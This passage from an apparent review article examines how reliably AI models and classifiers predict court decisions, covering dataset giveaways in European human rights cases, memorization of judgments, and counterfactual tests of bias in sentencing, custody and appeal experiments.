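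The comparison with the experts also needs care. They scored only about 51, even though at least one of them thought the text revealed the answer in a quarter of the claims, so they must have found the rest very difficult. Their instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim. An employment lawyer with the case file and a few hours to study it would presumably do better.

### Why "represented" meant no violation

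In the human rights data, the way researchers assembled the dataset created a strong clue to the outcome. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, examined the dataset that Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras released in 2019. Its training set has 3,551 cases with a violation and 3,549 without one, but 2,608 of those without one are applications that the court declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant missed a deadline. In those cases, according to Santosh and colleagues, the court did not examine whether the state had violated the Convention.

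The facts section of an inadmissibility decision almost always opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. A full judgment puts these details in a separate procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore appears in 68% of the cases without a violation but only 17% of those with one. Paragraph numbers are also a clue to the result. The facts start at paragraph 6.1 on average in violation cases, because the procedure section comes first, and at 1.8 in the others.

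A classifier built on Legal-BERT scored a macro-F1 of 81.2 on this dataset. When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.2, roughly what guessing would achieve. They then deleted the numbers from the training cases too, and the retrained classifier scored 82.7. The first classifier had therefore relied heavily on the paragraph numbers, even though a classifier could score just as well without them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed paragraph numbers one at a time, which could easily miss a clue that runs through the whole document.

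Similarly, adding the word "represented" to a case with a violation could change the prediction to no violation. Someone with some knowledge of how the court formats its documents could find this edit without a search program.

To find other misleading words, Santosh and colleagues trained very small decision trees, which predict the outcome from the presence or absence of a few words. They removed the words that the trees used, trained new trees on the remaining words, and repeated the process. An expert on the court then reviewed the removed words and separated the legally meaningful ones from the rest. Reviewing a list of words takes far less time than marking up whole cases.

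The expert rejected eight words for predicting whether there was any violation, including "represented", "national" and "lawyer". These choices are easy to accept, but others are more debatable. The expert asked whether a word could enter into legal reasoning by itself, and rejected "religious" because religion can come up under several articles. The expert also rejected "detained" for predicting which articles were at stake, although the word would help a lawyer recognize a case about the right to liberty.

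The researchers also treated text length and the identity of the accused state as distractions. A judge should not find a violation because the defendant is a particular country. However, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) deliberately kept country names in their data, because some states are notorious for violating certain rights and the judges know it. That makes the names useful for forecasting, but a state's record in other cases could hardly justify ruling against it in a new one.

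### Training a classifier to ignore a clue

A program can delete paragraph numbers, but it cannot delete a document's length, and the accused state may be obvious from the names of towns and courts. Santosh and colleagues therefore changed the training instead of the text, with a technique called gradient reversal. It has three components:

- A feature extractor $F$ turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers.
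- A classifier $C$ predicts the outcome $y$ from those numbers.
- One or more discriminators $D_k$ use the same numbers to predict something irrelevant, $y_k$, such as the accused state.

A neural network normally learns by calculating the gradient, which tells it how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The researchers insert a special layer between the feature extractor and each discriminator. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by a negative number. The discriminator gets better at identifying the state, while the feature extractor changes in ways that make the state harder to identify. In symbols,

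$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_c}\Big[L\big(C(F(x)),y\big)-\sum_k\lambda_k L\big(D_k(F(x)),y_k\big)\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\theta_{d_k}}L\big(D_k(F(x)),y_k\big)$$

$L$ measures error, and $\theta_f$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_{d_k}$ are the weights of the three components. $\lambda_k$ sets how much hiding attribute $k$ matters. Suppose raising one of the extractor's weights slightly would reduce the error on the outcome by 0.2 and the error on the state by 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the expression in brackets would rise by 0.3, so training lowers the weight and gives up some accuracy on the outcome to hide the state. With $\lambda=0.1$, the expression would fall by 0.15, so training raises the weight.

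The method hides only the listed attributes, and perhaps only from the discriminators used in training. A more powerful discriminator might still predict the state from the same numbers.

To see whether the classifiers now relied on better evidence, Santosh and colleagues compared them with paragraphs that legal experts had marked as relevant. If an expert marked five paragraphs in a case, they took the five that most influenced the classifier's prediction and counted how many were the same. These are the average percentages of matching paragraphs on the test cases:

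| Task | Random choice | Ordinary classifier | Paragraph numbers removed | Gradient reversal as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Which of the invoked articles did it violate? | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

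The paragraphs that most influenced the ordinary classifier in the first row, which has a macro-F1 of 81.2, matched the expert's hardly more often than randomly chosen paragraphs would. Gradient reversal improved the match with the expert by about three or four points on every task, and the gain was statistically significant on all but the last. It had little effect on accuracy. Macro-F1 fell from 82.7 to 81.5 on the first task and rose from 67.3 to 69.3 on the last.

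The gains were measured on only 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the others. In the first task, the expert who marked the paragraphs had also chosen the words to suppress, which may have helped the classifier agree with her. The gains were about as large in the other tasks, which used paragraphs marked for an earlier study, so her double role is probably not the main explanation.

More than half of the influential paragraphs still didn't match. The classifiers may have been using other clues that nobody had listed. How high the score could go is also unclear, because Santosh and colleagues knew of no study measuring how often two experts on the court mark the same paragraphs.

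### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues avoided the problem of finding every giveaway by using documents from before the decision. When the Strasbourg court asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and its questions to the government. This often happens years before the judgment. The researchers trained classifiers on these early summaries, then trained the same types of classifier on the facts in the final decisions for the same cases. Each test used cases from a single year, with earlier cases for training. The table gives the macro-F1 for a support vector machine (SVM), which uses short runs of words, and for H-BERT, a neural network:

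| Year decided | SVM, early summary | SVM, final decision | H-BERT, early summary | H-BERT, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

From 2016 to 2019, outcomes were always much easier to predict from final decisions than from early summaries. Cutting the final facts to the length of the early summaries made little difference to the SVM, so length was not the reason. The SVM's 100 most important features averaged 2.5 words with final decisions and 1.4 with early summaries. Watson and colleagues also found most of their giveaways in longer phrases.

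Missing facts also contribute to the gap. The early summaries contain only the applicant's side, while the final facts also reflect the government's reply. Even a lawyer would make worse predictions after hearing from only one party. The experiment cannot separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of giveaways.

Layout may also account for part of it. Medvedeva and colleagues counted some inadmissible applications as cases without a violation, the same mixture that made "represented" a strong clue. Their H-BERT read only the first eight paragraphs, where the standard sentence about the applicant appears. That might be why H-BERT did much better than the SVM on final decisions but no better on the early summaries, which all have the same layout.

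The odd results for 2020 would fit this explanation. On final decisions from that year, the study's three classifiers correctly labelled at least 90% of the cases without a violation, but mislabelled 54–62% of the cases with one. That pattern would make sense if full judgments had started to look like inadmissibility decisions, but this is only a guess. Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the results, and they report that the format of the court's decisions had not changed.

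*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, distinguishes three tasks that other papers all call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the result in the full text of a judgment, as DeepSeek did when it labelled claims for Watson and colleagues. Outcome-based categorization means sorting decided cases by their results, usually from the rest of the judgment. Only outcome forecasting predicts a future decision. H-BERT scored 0.92 for 2019 on categorization and 0.64 on forecasting.

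Some categorization studies include a little identification by mistake. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues had overly optimistic results because its inputs still contained passages in which the court referred to the outcome. Later work that corrected this averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles, compared with 79% over three in the original study.

Forecasting is now possible on a much larger scale. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 US civil cases. After each filing, their model estimates the probability that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that records the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. The model also uses the outcomes of similar cases and the judge's record, but only from cases that ended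 before the new one began. They trained it on the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

The model was right 61% of the time, while always answering "loss" would be right in about 44% of the cases in the collection. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time, so it can identify some predictable cases. After Lera and colleagues took the length of cases into account, the forecasts did not become more certain as more documents arrived. This suggests that hints of a coming settlement in late filings are not responsible for much of the accuracy.

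### When the model has already read the judgment

Carefully selecting documents does not help if an LLM learned the outcome during training. Many judgments are public, and so are news reports and articles about them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in early experiments that LLMs had memorized human rights cases, especially famous ones. They therefore tested GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases published from April 2025 onwards. But the model's training data ran until the end of August 2025, so it could have included about half of these cases.

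GPT-5.4 predicted 17 or 18 of 22 outcomes correctly, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have got 17 right. This tiny sample gives no evidence that a strong recent model can forecast this court's less famous decisions, even from facts the court wrote itself.

The simplest safeguard is to use only cases decided after a model's training data ends, but a new model has few such cases at first. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) makes this point about financial forecasts and offers a way to detect memory. The method adds up the probabilities a model gives to the two answers that name a direction. For Llama 3.3, this total was clearly above zero for events before its training data ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero for events in the following year. A sudden drop at that date is hard to explain except by memory, since the events did not suddenly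 become harder to predict.

The date of a case, however, can be a misleading guide to whether a model has already seen the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether clinical trials will run to completion. Sorting trials by when their results appeared in the official registry does not rule out that news of them was already in the training data. Every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before Claude's training ended, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's ended. The same problem arises when a court announces a decision at a hearing and publishes its written reasons months later.

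Another method is to disguise the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on passages from US judgments that cite an earlier case. The model has to pick the correct holding, meaning the legal point the earlier case is cited for, from five options. Given only the earlier case's citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had clearly memorized something about many of the cases. Yet replacing names and citations with invented ones lowered the scores of models designed to choose among fixed options by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. As with the paragraph numbers, a model can do about as well without an available shortcut. The task is to identify a legal point rather than to predict who wins, so memory might matter more for predicting outcomes.

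Changing the names also fails to disguise a case with memorable facts. Any English lawyer would recognize the case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, even with different names. Still, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also changed the names, and their models scored near chance, which suggests that the models made little use of any memory of the outcomes.

Researchers can also test a model's memory of a benchmark by quizzing it on the wording. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which models pick the option that matches the text of a tax-law benchmark, and corrects for any tendency to favour a particular position in the list. A score well above chance suggests that the model saw the benchmark in training. The project also created new tax cases that no model could have read. *LP-Eval* (2026), which studies summaries of legal points from EU court decisions, compares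 results on five much-discussed decisions with results on recent ones. Better results on the much-discussed decisions could be a sign of memory, but they could also arise because the court explained those decisions unusually clearly.

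## Do the parties' identity and likeability change the answer?

A predictor without access to the judgment can still be influenced by who the parties are. In Dai and Lin's experiment, details such as a defendant's looks or wealth rarely changed the predicted charge, but the experiment did not test sentences, over which judges have more discretion. Other experiments cover prison terms, the care of children after a divorce, a war crimes appeal and a claim for damages. At one extreme, the defendant's ethnicity changed some LLMs' sentences by more than a tenth. At the other, the parties' characters made no difference in any of GPT-5's 200 runs on one case.

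### Changing one attribute at a time

It is hard to tell from past judgments whether ethnicity affects a sentence. If Black defendants receive longer sentences for theft than white ones, part of the difference may come from the value of the goods or earlier convictions. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing one attribute of a case and keeping everything else the same. In the case of the stolen drill, a tester would ask for Daniel Reed's sentence once with the word "white" and once with "Black". If the answers are reliably four months and six months, the word caused the two-month difference.

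The flip rate shows how often the answer changes, but not in which direction. For that, the tester needs the average effect. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two versions of a case and $f$ is the predicted sentence, it is

$$\text{average effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_b)-f(x_a)\big]$$

A predictor that adds two months for Black defendants in half of the cases and takes off two months in the other half has a flip rate of 100% but an average effect of zero. If it instead adds two months in one case out of ten and never takes any off, its flip rate is only 10%, but all of the harm falls on Black defendants.

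An LLM can decide both versions of a case without remembering the first. A human judge would recognize the case the second time, so experimenters give each version to different judges and compare the groups. Judges also differ from one another, so experimenters need many of them to detect a small effect, and few judges volunteer.

It is hard to change only one attribute of a party, because an LLM fills in details that the text leaves out. Changing the defendant's job to farmer, for example, may also lead the model to treat him as poor. *Silicon Formalism* discusses this objection, which comes from Gui and Toubia. The tester also has to be sure that the attribute is an extra-legal factor in that case.

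### Eleven hundred Chinese judgments

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied this method to prison sentences on a large scale. They started from LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese judgments in which legal experts had marked details about the people and the proceedings. They selected 1,100 of these judgments and 65 features that should not affect the sentence.

Twenty-five of the features concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's religion or the season. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's age, the defence lawyer's wealth or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The features have 161 possible values in total, and 1,100 × 161 gives the 177,100 texts in the dataset.

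Each text contains a short sentence such as "Defendant is female", which is the only part that varies between versions. The prompt includes an instruction to treat this sentence as true if it contradicts anything else in the case.

Hu and colleagues excluded cases in which the feature they were varying matters legally. For instance, they left out bribery and other crimes that officials commit in office when they varied the defendant's occupation, and defendants under 18 or over 75 when they varied age.

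Some of the remaining features are still not clearly irrelevant. Hu and colleagues point out that higher courts usually handle the more serious cases. Predicting a longer sentence when a higher court hears the case could therefore be sensible, even though the court's rank doesn't justify a harsher punishment. The same may be true of restrictions on the defendant's freedom before trial. Both features were among those that most often affected sentences.

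Each model was prompted to act as a judge who knows Chinese law, assume there were no mitigating factors beyond those in the text, and return only the charge, the verdict and the sentence in months. The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results describe a generation of models that newer ones have replaced.

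### Inconsistency, bias and unequal error

Inconsistency, the first of the study's three measures, is the average flip rate across the features, with more weight for features that apply to more cases. At temperature 0, it ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3% across the 15 models tested at that setting.

These figures include an unknown amount of random variation, because Hu and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed when the text stayed the same. In their tests, Nova Lite's inconsistency rose from 18.6% at temperature 0 to 83.7% at temperature 1. The features were the same at both settings, so most of the 83.7% must be due to randomness, and some of the 18.6% may be too.

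The second measure, bias, looks for changes in a consistent direction. For each feature, Hu and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1)=\gamma+\sum_j \alpha_j\,\text{Treated}_j+\sum_i \beta_i\,\text{ID}_i+\varepsilon$$

$\text{Treated}_j$ is 1 if the text has the value under test, such as "female", and 0 otherwise. The $\text{ID}$ terms give every case its own baseline, so $\alpha_j$ measures the difference between versions of the same case. Because of the logarithm, $\alpha_j$ is roughly the proportional change in sentence length, so a value of 0.10 means a sentence about 10.5% longer.

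Each model had 96 such comparisons, and about ten of them would pass a 10% significance test by chance alone. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely chance was to produce as many significant results as they found. For 14 of the 15 models, chance was very unlikely to produce that many. The exception was LFM 40B, which also had the highest inconsistency. Microsoft's Phi 4 responded to 39 of the 65 features.

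That is probably because random variation makes small effects harder to detect. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the number of features with a significant effect on Phi 4 fell from 39 to 12. But the same bias would be no better for a defendant if random variation hid it. Counting significant features is therefore a poor way to compare models.

The sizes of the effects are more informative. The next table converts some of the published coefficients into approximate percentage changes in the sentence:

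| Change to the defendant | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | −2.8% | +5.7% | +11.0% | +11.4% |
| Ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | +1.7% | −8.7% | −10.4% | −11.8% |
| No savings instead of a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% | no significant effect | −4.7% |

Most of the other significant effects were between 1% and 6%. On a five-year sentence, 2% is about five weeks and 11.4% is about seven months.

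Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, citing leniency towards women as an example. But three of the four models in the table gave women longer sentences. If the models had simply learned the habits of Chinese courts, they should also have been more lenient towards women.

Some of the effects may come from the wording. Each value of an attribute is worded only one way, so the test cannot separate the effect of being poor from the effect of the phrase "has no savings". Qwen2.5 72B gave sentences about 2% longer for crimes committed in summer than in spring, which is hard to attribute to social prejudice. GLM-4 gave sentences about 7% longer when the judge had no savings, and GLM-4 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results. Testing several phrasings of each attribute would show which effects come from the attribute itself.

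The third measure, which Hu and colleagues call imbalanced inaccuracy, is whether predictions are further from the real sentence for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months. A model that predicts 100 months for a man and 200 for a woman is biased, but equally inaccurate for both. If it predicts 150 for the man and 200 for the woman, it is biased and also less accurate for the woman. All but one or two of the models, depending on the threshold, had more of these differences than chance would explain.

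This measure is harder to interpret, because the court sentenced only the real defendant. If that defendant was a man, nobody knows what a woman would have received, so the calculation uses his sentence for both. The measure also overlaps with the measure of bias. If a model is generally too harsh, anything that lengthens the sentences it predicts also makes them less accurate.

The models' predicted sentences do seem to have been much too long. They were off by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many must have been several times too long. Sentences that long would hurt most defendants far more than any of the biases in the table.

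Hu and colleagues also found that a model's size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference to its biases. But the release dates span only about a year, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Dividing the children's time between Adam and Eve

The effect of gender is easier to isolate when one version of the case does not mention it. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) describes a divorcing Czech couple who cannot agree on the care of their two children. One version calls the parents Adam and Eve, and the other calls them Parent1 and Parent2. Parent2, like Eve, took parental leave with both children, is three years younger and earns slightly less.

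The last sentence of each text gives one of the parents one of nine problems: depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, gaming all night, violence towards the children, violence towards the other parent, excessive control of the children, or moving them to another city without consent. The researchers then asked what percentage of the time the children should spend with each parent. They gave each combination to four models 20 times, and 2,494 of the 2,880 runs produced a usable answer.

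Czech law on care after divorce is gender-neutral and puts the child's best interests first, so the problems should affect the answer but the parent's gender should not. In practice, mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012, so a forecaster would have some reason to favour Eve. But the prompt told the models to apply Czech law and say how much time the children *should* spend with each parent.

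The table shows the average percentage of time for the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

The last column is Eve's lead over Adam minus Parent2's lead over Parent1. The subtraction removes the effects of parental leave, income and the order of the parents, which are the same in both versions. This matters for Llama 3.3, which gave Eve three points more than Adam but also Parent2 three points more than Parent1. Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral baseline, but Llama 3.3 gave her slightly less.

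Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a parent who regularly left bruises on the other parent 27% of the children's time when the parent was named Adam and 68% when named Eve, but about 30% with either neutral label. A parent who regularly bruised the children received 8% as Adam, 67% as Eve and 3% with either neutral label. The pattern reversed for heroin use, with 19% for Adam and 5% for Eve.

If these figures are right, the model would leave children mostly with a violent mother. However, the two parents' shares seem to have been swapped in some of them. Eve's 68% for partner violence is close to 70%, the share left over from Parent2's 30%. Her average for gaming was 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.4, which fits 15 answers of 40% and four of 60%. GPT-5 nano's figures for a mother who bruised her children fit 18 answers of zero, one of 10% and one of 100%.

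The program may sometimes have recorded the percentages in the wrong order. Or the model may have confused the violent parent with the victim, which would itself be a gender bias if it happened only when the violent parent was a woman. The final dataset generally omits the text of the models' answers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Harašta and colleagues present their results as preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance. They also used mainly the cheaper models that a layperson might consult, not the most capable ones. There is reasonable evidence of some gender effect in this case, since three of the four models leaned the same way, but the size of the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 is doubtful until someone checks the original answers.

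### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

The texts in these two studies were short and included no legal arguments. In the war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran gave LLMs nearly everything an appeal court would have.

Spamann and Klöhn had adapted the case from the real appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who supplied the Bosnian Serb army. The trial court convicted him of aiding that army's crimes. The main question on appeal was whether the law requires "specific direction", meaning that the defendant aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort.

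The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a real decision holding that specific direction is not required, which supports the conviction, and the other half received one holding that it is required, which supports reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

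The experiment uses a 2 × 2 factorial design, which combines two precedents with two defendants to make four versions of the case. Every decision provides evidence about both factors, so this design needs fewer judges than two separate experiments would. Each of the 31 judges decided one version within an hour. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times at temperature 0.7, with a different seed each time. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students.

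These are the percentages of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

Overall, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 56% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's 93% of the time. Contrary to expectation, they upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal. For GPT-4o, a precedent for reversal lowered the share of upheld convictions from 98% to 76%, while whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference.

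Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o follows precedent, but it does so only in a relative sense. Even when the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three times out of four. Posner and Saran suspect that it learned to imitate appeal courts, which uphold most decisions. The students responded more strongly to the precedent. However, the precedent was not binding, so a judge who declined to follow it did not necessarily break any rule.

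The result for the human judges depends on very few of them. Almost all of the sympathy effect comes from the two versions in which the precedent supported conviction. The percentages imply that ten judges saw the sympathetic defendant in these versions and seven saw the unsympathetic one, so six votes to reverse account for most of the effect.

The two defendants differ in nationality as well as likeability. One is a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges may have responded to that difference. Remorse could even be legally relevant. Posner and Saran accept that it might suggest Horvat lacked the guilty intent the crime requires, though none of the judges gave this as a reason.

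None of the judges mentioned sympathy. They justified their decisions with ordinary legal arguments, so someone who read only their reasons would not have suspected that the defendant's character mattered. Spamann and Klöhn could see its influence only by comparing the versions. The same could happen with an LLM whose explanations cite only statutes and precedents.

### Could GPT-4o imitate the judges?

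Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o forecast how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in each version. Its forecast was 18 (72%) for three versions and 17 (68%) for the fourth, while the actual shares ranged from 40% to 100%. Sympathy therefore barely affected its forecasts either.

Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account when deciding the case did not make sympathy affect its decisions significantly either. It sometimes mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation, but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Sympathy had a significant effect only when GPT-4o played a legal scholar who had to say whether the trial court was correct. In that role, as Posner and Saran describe it, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

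Other models gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini showed no sympathy effect at either of two temperatures. Llama 4 Scout showed the effect at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 showed it only at the higher one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at the lower temperature and showed no effect at the higher one.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it worked from summaries, but this does not fit their own description of the experiment. GPT-4o received summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, which were too long for it. The details that made the defendant likeable were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

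### Whose law applies to a car accident?

A war crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, so Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with an ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. Klerman and Spamann had designed the case and given it to 61 US federal judges. In the case, Gary Rodgers was driving when his friend Beatrice Parker was severely injured in an accident. Her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life were worth $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

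This time the experiment varied three things, which gives a 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight versions:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.
- The accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
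- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party. The details included whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, and whether they cared for a sick aunt or worked as a bouncer.

The judges had 50 minutes. GPT-5 received the same memoranda, cases and statutes, and decided each version 25 times. This is how often each chose the law that the experimenters considered correct:

| Court | Accident in | Correct law | Judges | GPT-5 |
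|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska, no limit | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas, limit | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska, no limit | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, limit | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges were right 52% of the time and GPT-5 was always right. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges. They chose Kansas law, which favours the defendant, in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic defendant and in 9 of 31 with a sympathetic plaintiff.

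The limit on damages seems to have influenced the judges. They chose the correct law in 23 of 33 cases when it gave Parker full compensation, but in only 9 of 28 when it did not. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to do justice to a badly injured woman, whether or not she was likeable. They consider this explanation plausible but unproven, because so few judges took part.

The number of wrong answers among the judges is also debatable. The materials list several connections that a South Dakota court should consider, including the place of the injury, and Posner and Saran doubt that the law always requires a judge to choose the state where both people lived. If the law leaves some discretion, choosing the other state may be legitimate. But in 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions counted as wrong, the judges made a recognizable mistake by relying on where the parties lived at the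 time of the lawsuit instead of at the time of the accident.

Under the Wyoming rule, which leaves much less room for argument, 10 of 13 judges were right, compared with all 100 of GPT-5's runs. But those judges were in a hurry, so the result is only weak evidence of how GPT-5 compares with judges who have law clerks and several weeks.

None of the other seven models showed a sympathy effect, though some were much worse at applying the law. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 79% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard in every run and the Wyoming rule in none, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived, regardless of the governing rule.

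### Why some tests find bias and others do not

The tests behind these seemingly contradictory results differ in how small an influence they can detect. A slight influence can change a prison term by a few weeks, but only a strong enough influence can change a decision to uphold or reverse. If the law and the arguments clearly favour one side, a model could be slightly biased towards the likeable party and still give the same answer every time.

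The amount of legal guidance also differed. Hu and colleagues gave the models the facts of a crime and a few general rules on sentencing, and did not let them explain their answers. The law often allows a wide range of sentences for the same offence, and a model with little guidance may be more easily swayed by an irrelevant detail. In the car accident case, the models had both sides' arguments and the text of the relevant law, and they had to write a short justification.

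The models also differed, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no sympathy effect in the war crimes appeal, but it gave Eve about five points more in the Czech divorce because of her name. A model can apparently be neutral in one task but not in another, though the Czech figure may partly reflect chance.

Small experiments can also miss effects that large ones detect. In 50 runs for each defendant, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction in 90% of runs and the unsympathetic defendant's in 84%. The margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 13 points. For the human judges in the car accident case, the margin is about 23 points, so a substantial sympathy effect could have gone undetected. Hu and colleagues compared versions of about a thousand cases and could detect changes of 1% or 2%.

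GPT-5's 200 perfect results are much more precise, but they all concern one accident. A different dispute could reveal a bias that this one did not.

Finally, the effect of a party's likeability may differ from the effect of gender or ethnicity. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments changed a party's gender or ethnicity while keeping everything else the same. GPT-5's decisions did not depend on whether Rodgers was a paramedic or a drug dealer, but that is little evidence of how it would sentence a Han Chinese defendant and an otherwise identical defendant from a minority.

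## Do predictions change when a legally decisive fact changes?

In the car accident case, GPT-5 ignored the parties' characters, but under the Wyoming rule it changed its answer when the accident moved from Nebraska to Kansas. A good predictor has to ignore legally irrelevant facts and respond to decisive ones. A program that always answers "guilty" passes every test of stability, but it would still answer "guilty" if someone edited the facts so that Daniel Reed meant to return the drill.

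Only changing a legally decisive fact can expose such a program, but someone must then work out the new correct outcome. One way to avoid this difficulty is to invent both the law and the cases.

### Six conditions for an invented benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

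1. They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

A short program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 ineligible cases that failed that condition and filled in their other facts at random. Each case also included 52 irrelevant items. Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on these cases, and they gave the right answer in 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new ones.

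He then took claimants who met every condition except possibly the age condition and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output of two networks did not depend on age or sex, so they would have classified a child as eligible for a pension benefit. The third network's output changed with age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks classified claimants as if the distance condition were always met.

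They could ignore two conditions out of six and still be right 99% of the time because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network knows only four of the conditions. It rejects the 800 ineligible claimants designed to fail one of those four. The other 400 were designed to fail one of the two unknown conditions, but the rest of their facts are random. If each known condition has an even chance of failing, only one in 16 of these claimants meets all four:

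$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{2400-400\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4}{2400}=\frac{2375}{2400}\approx 99\%$$

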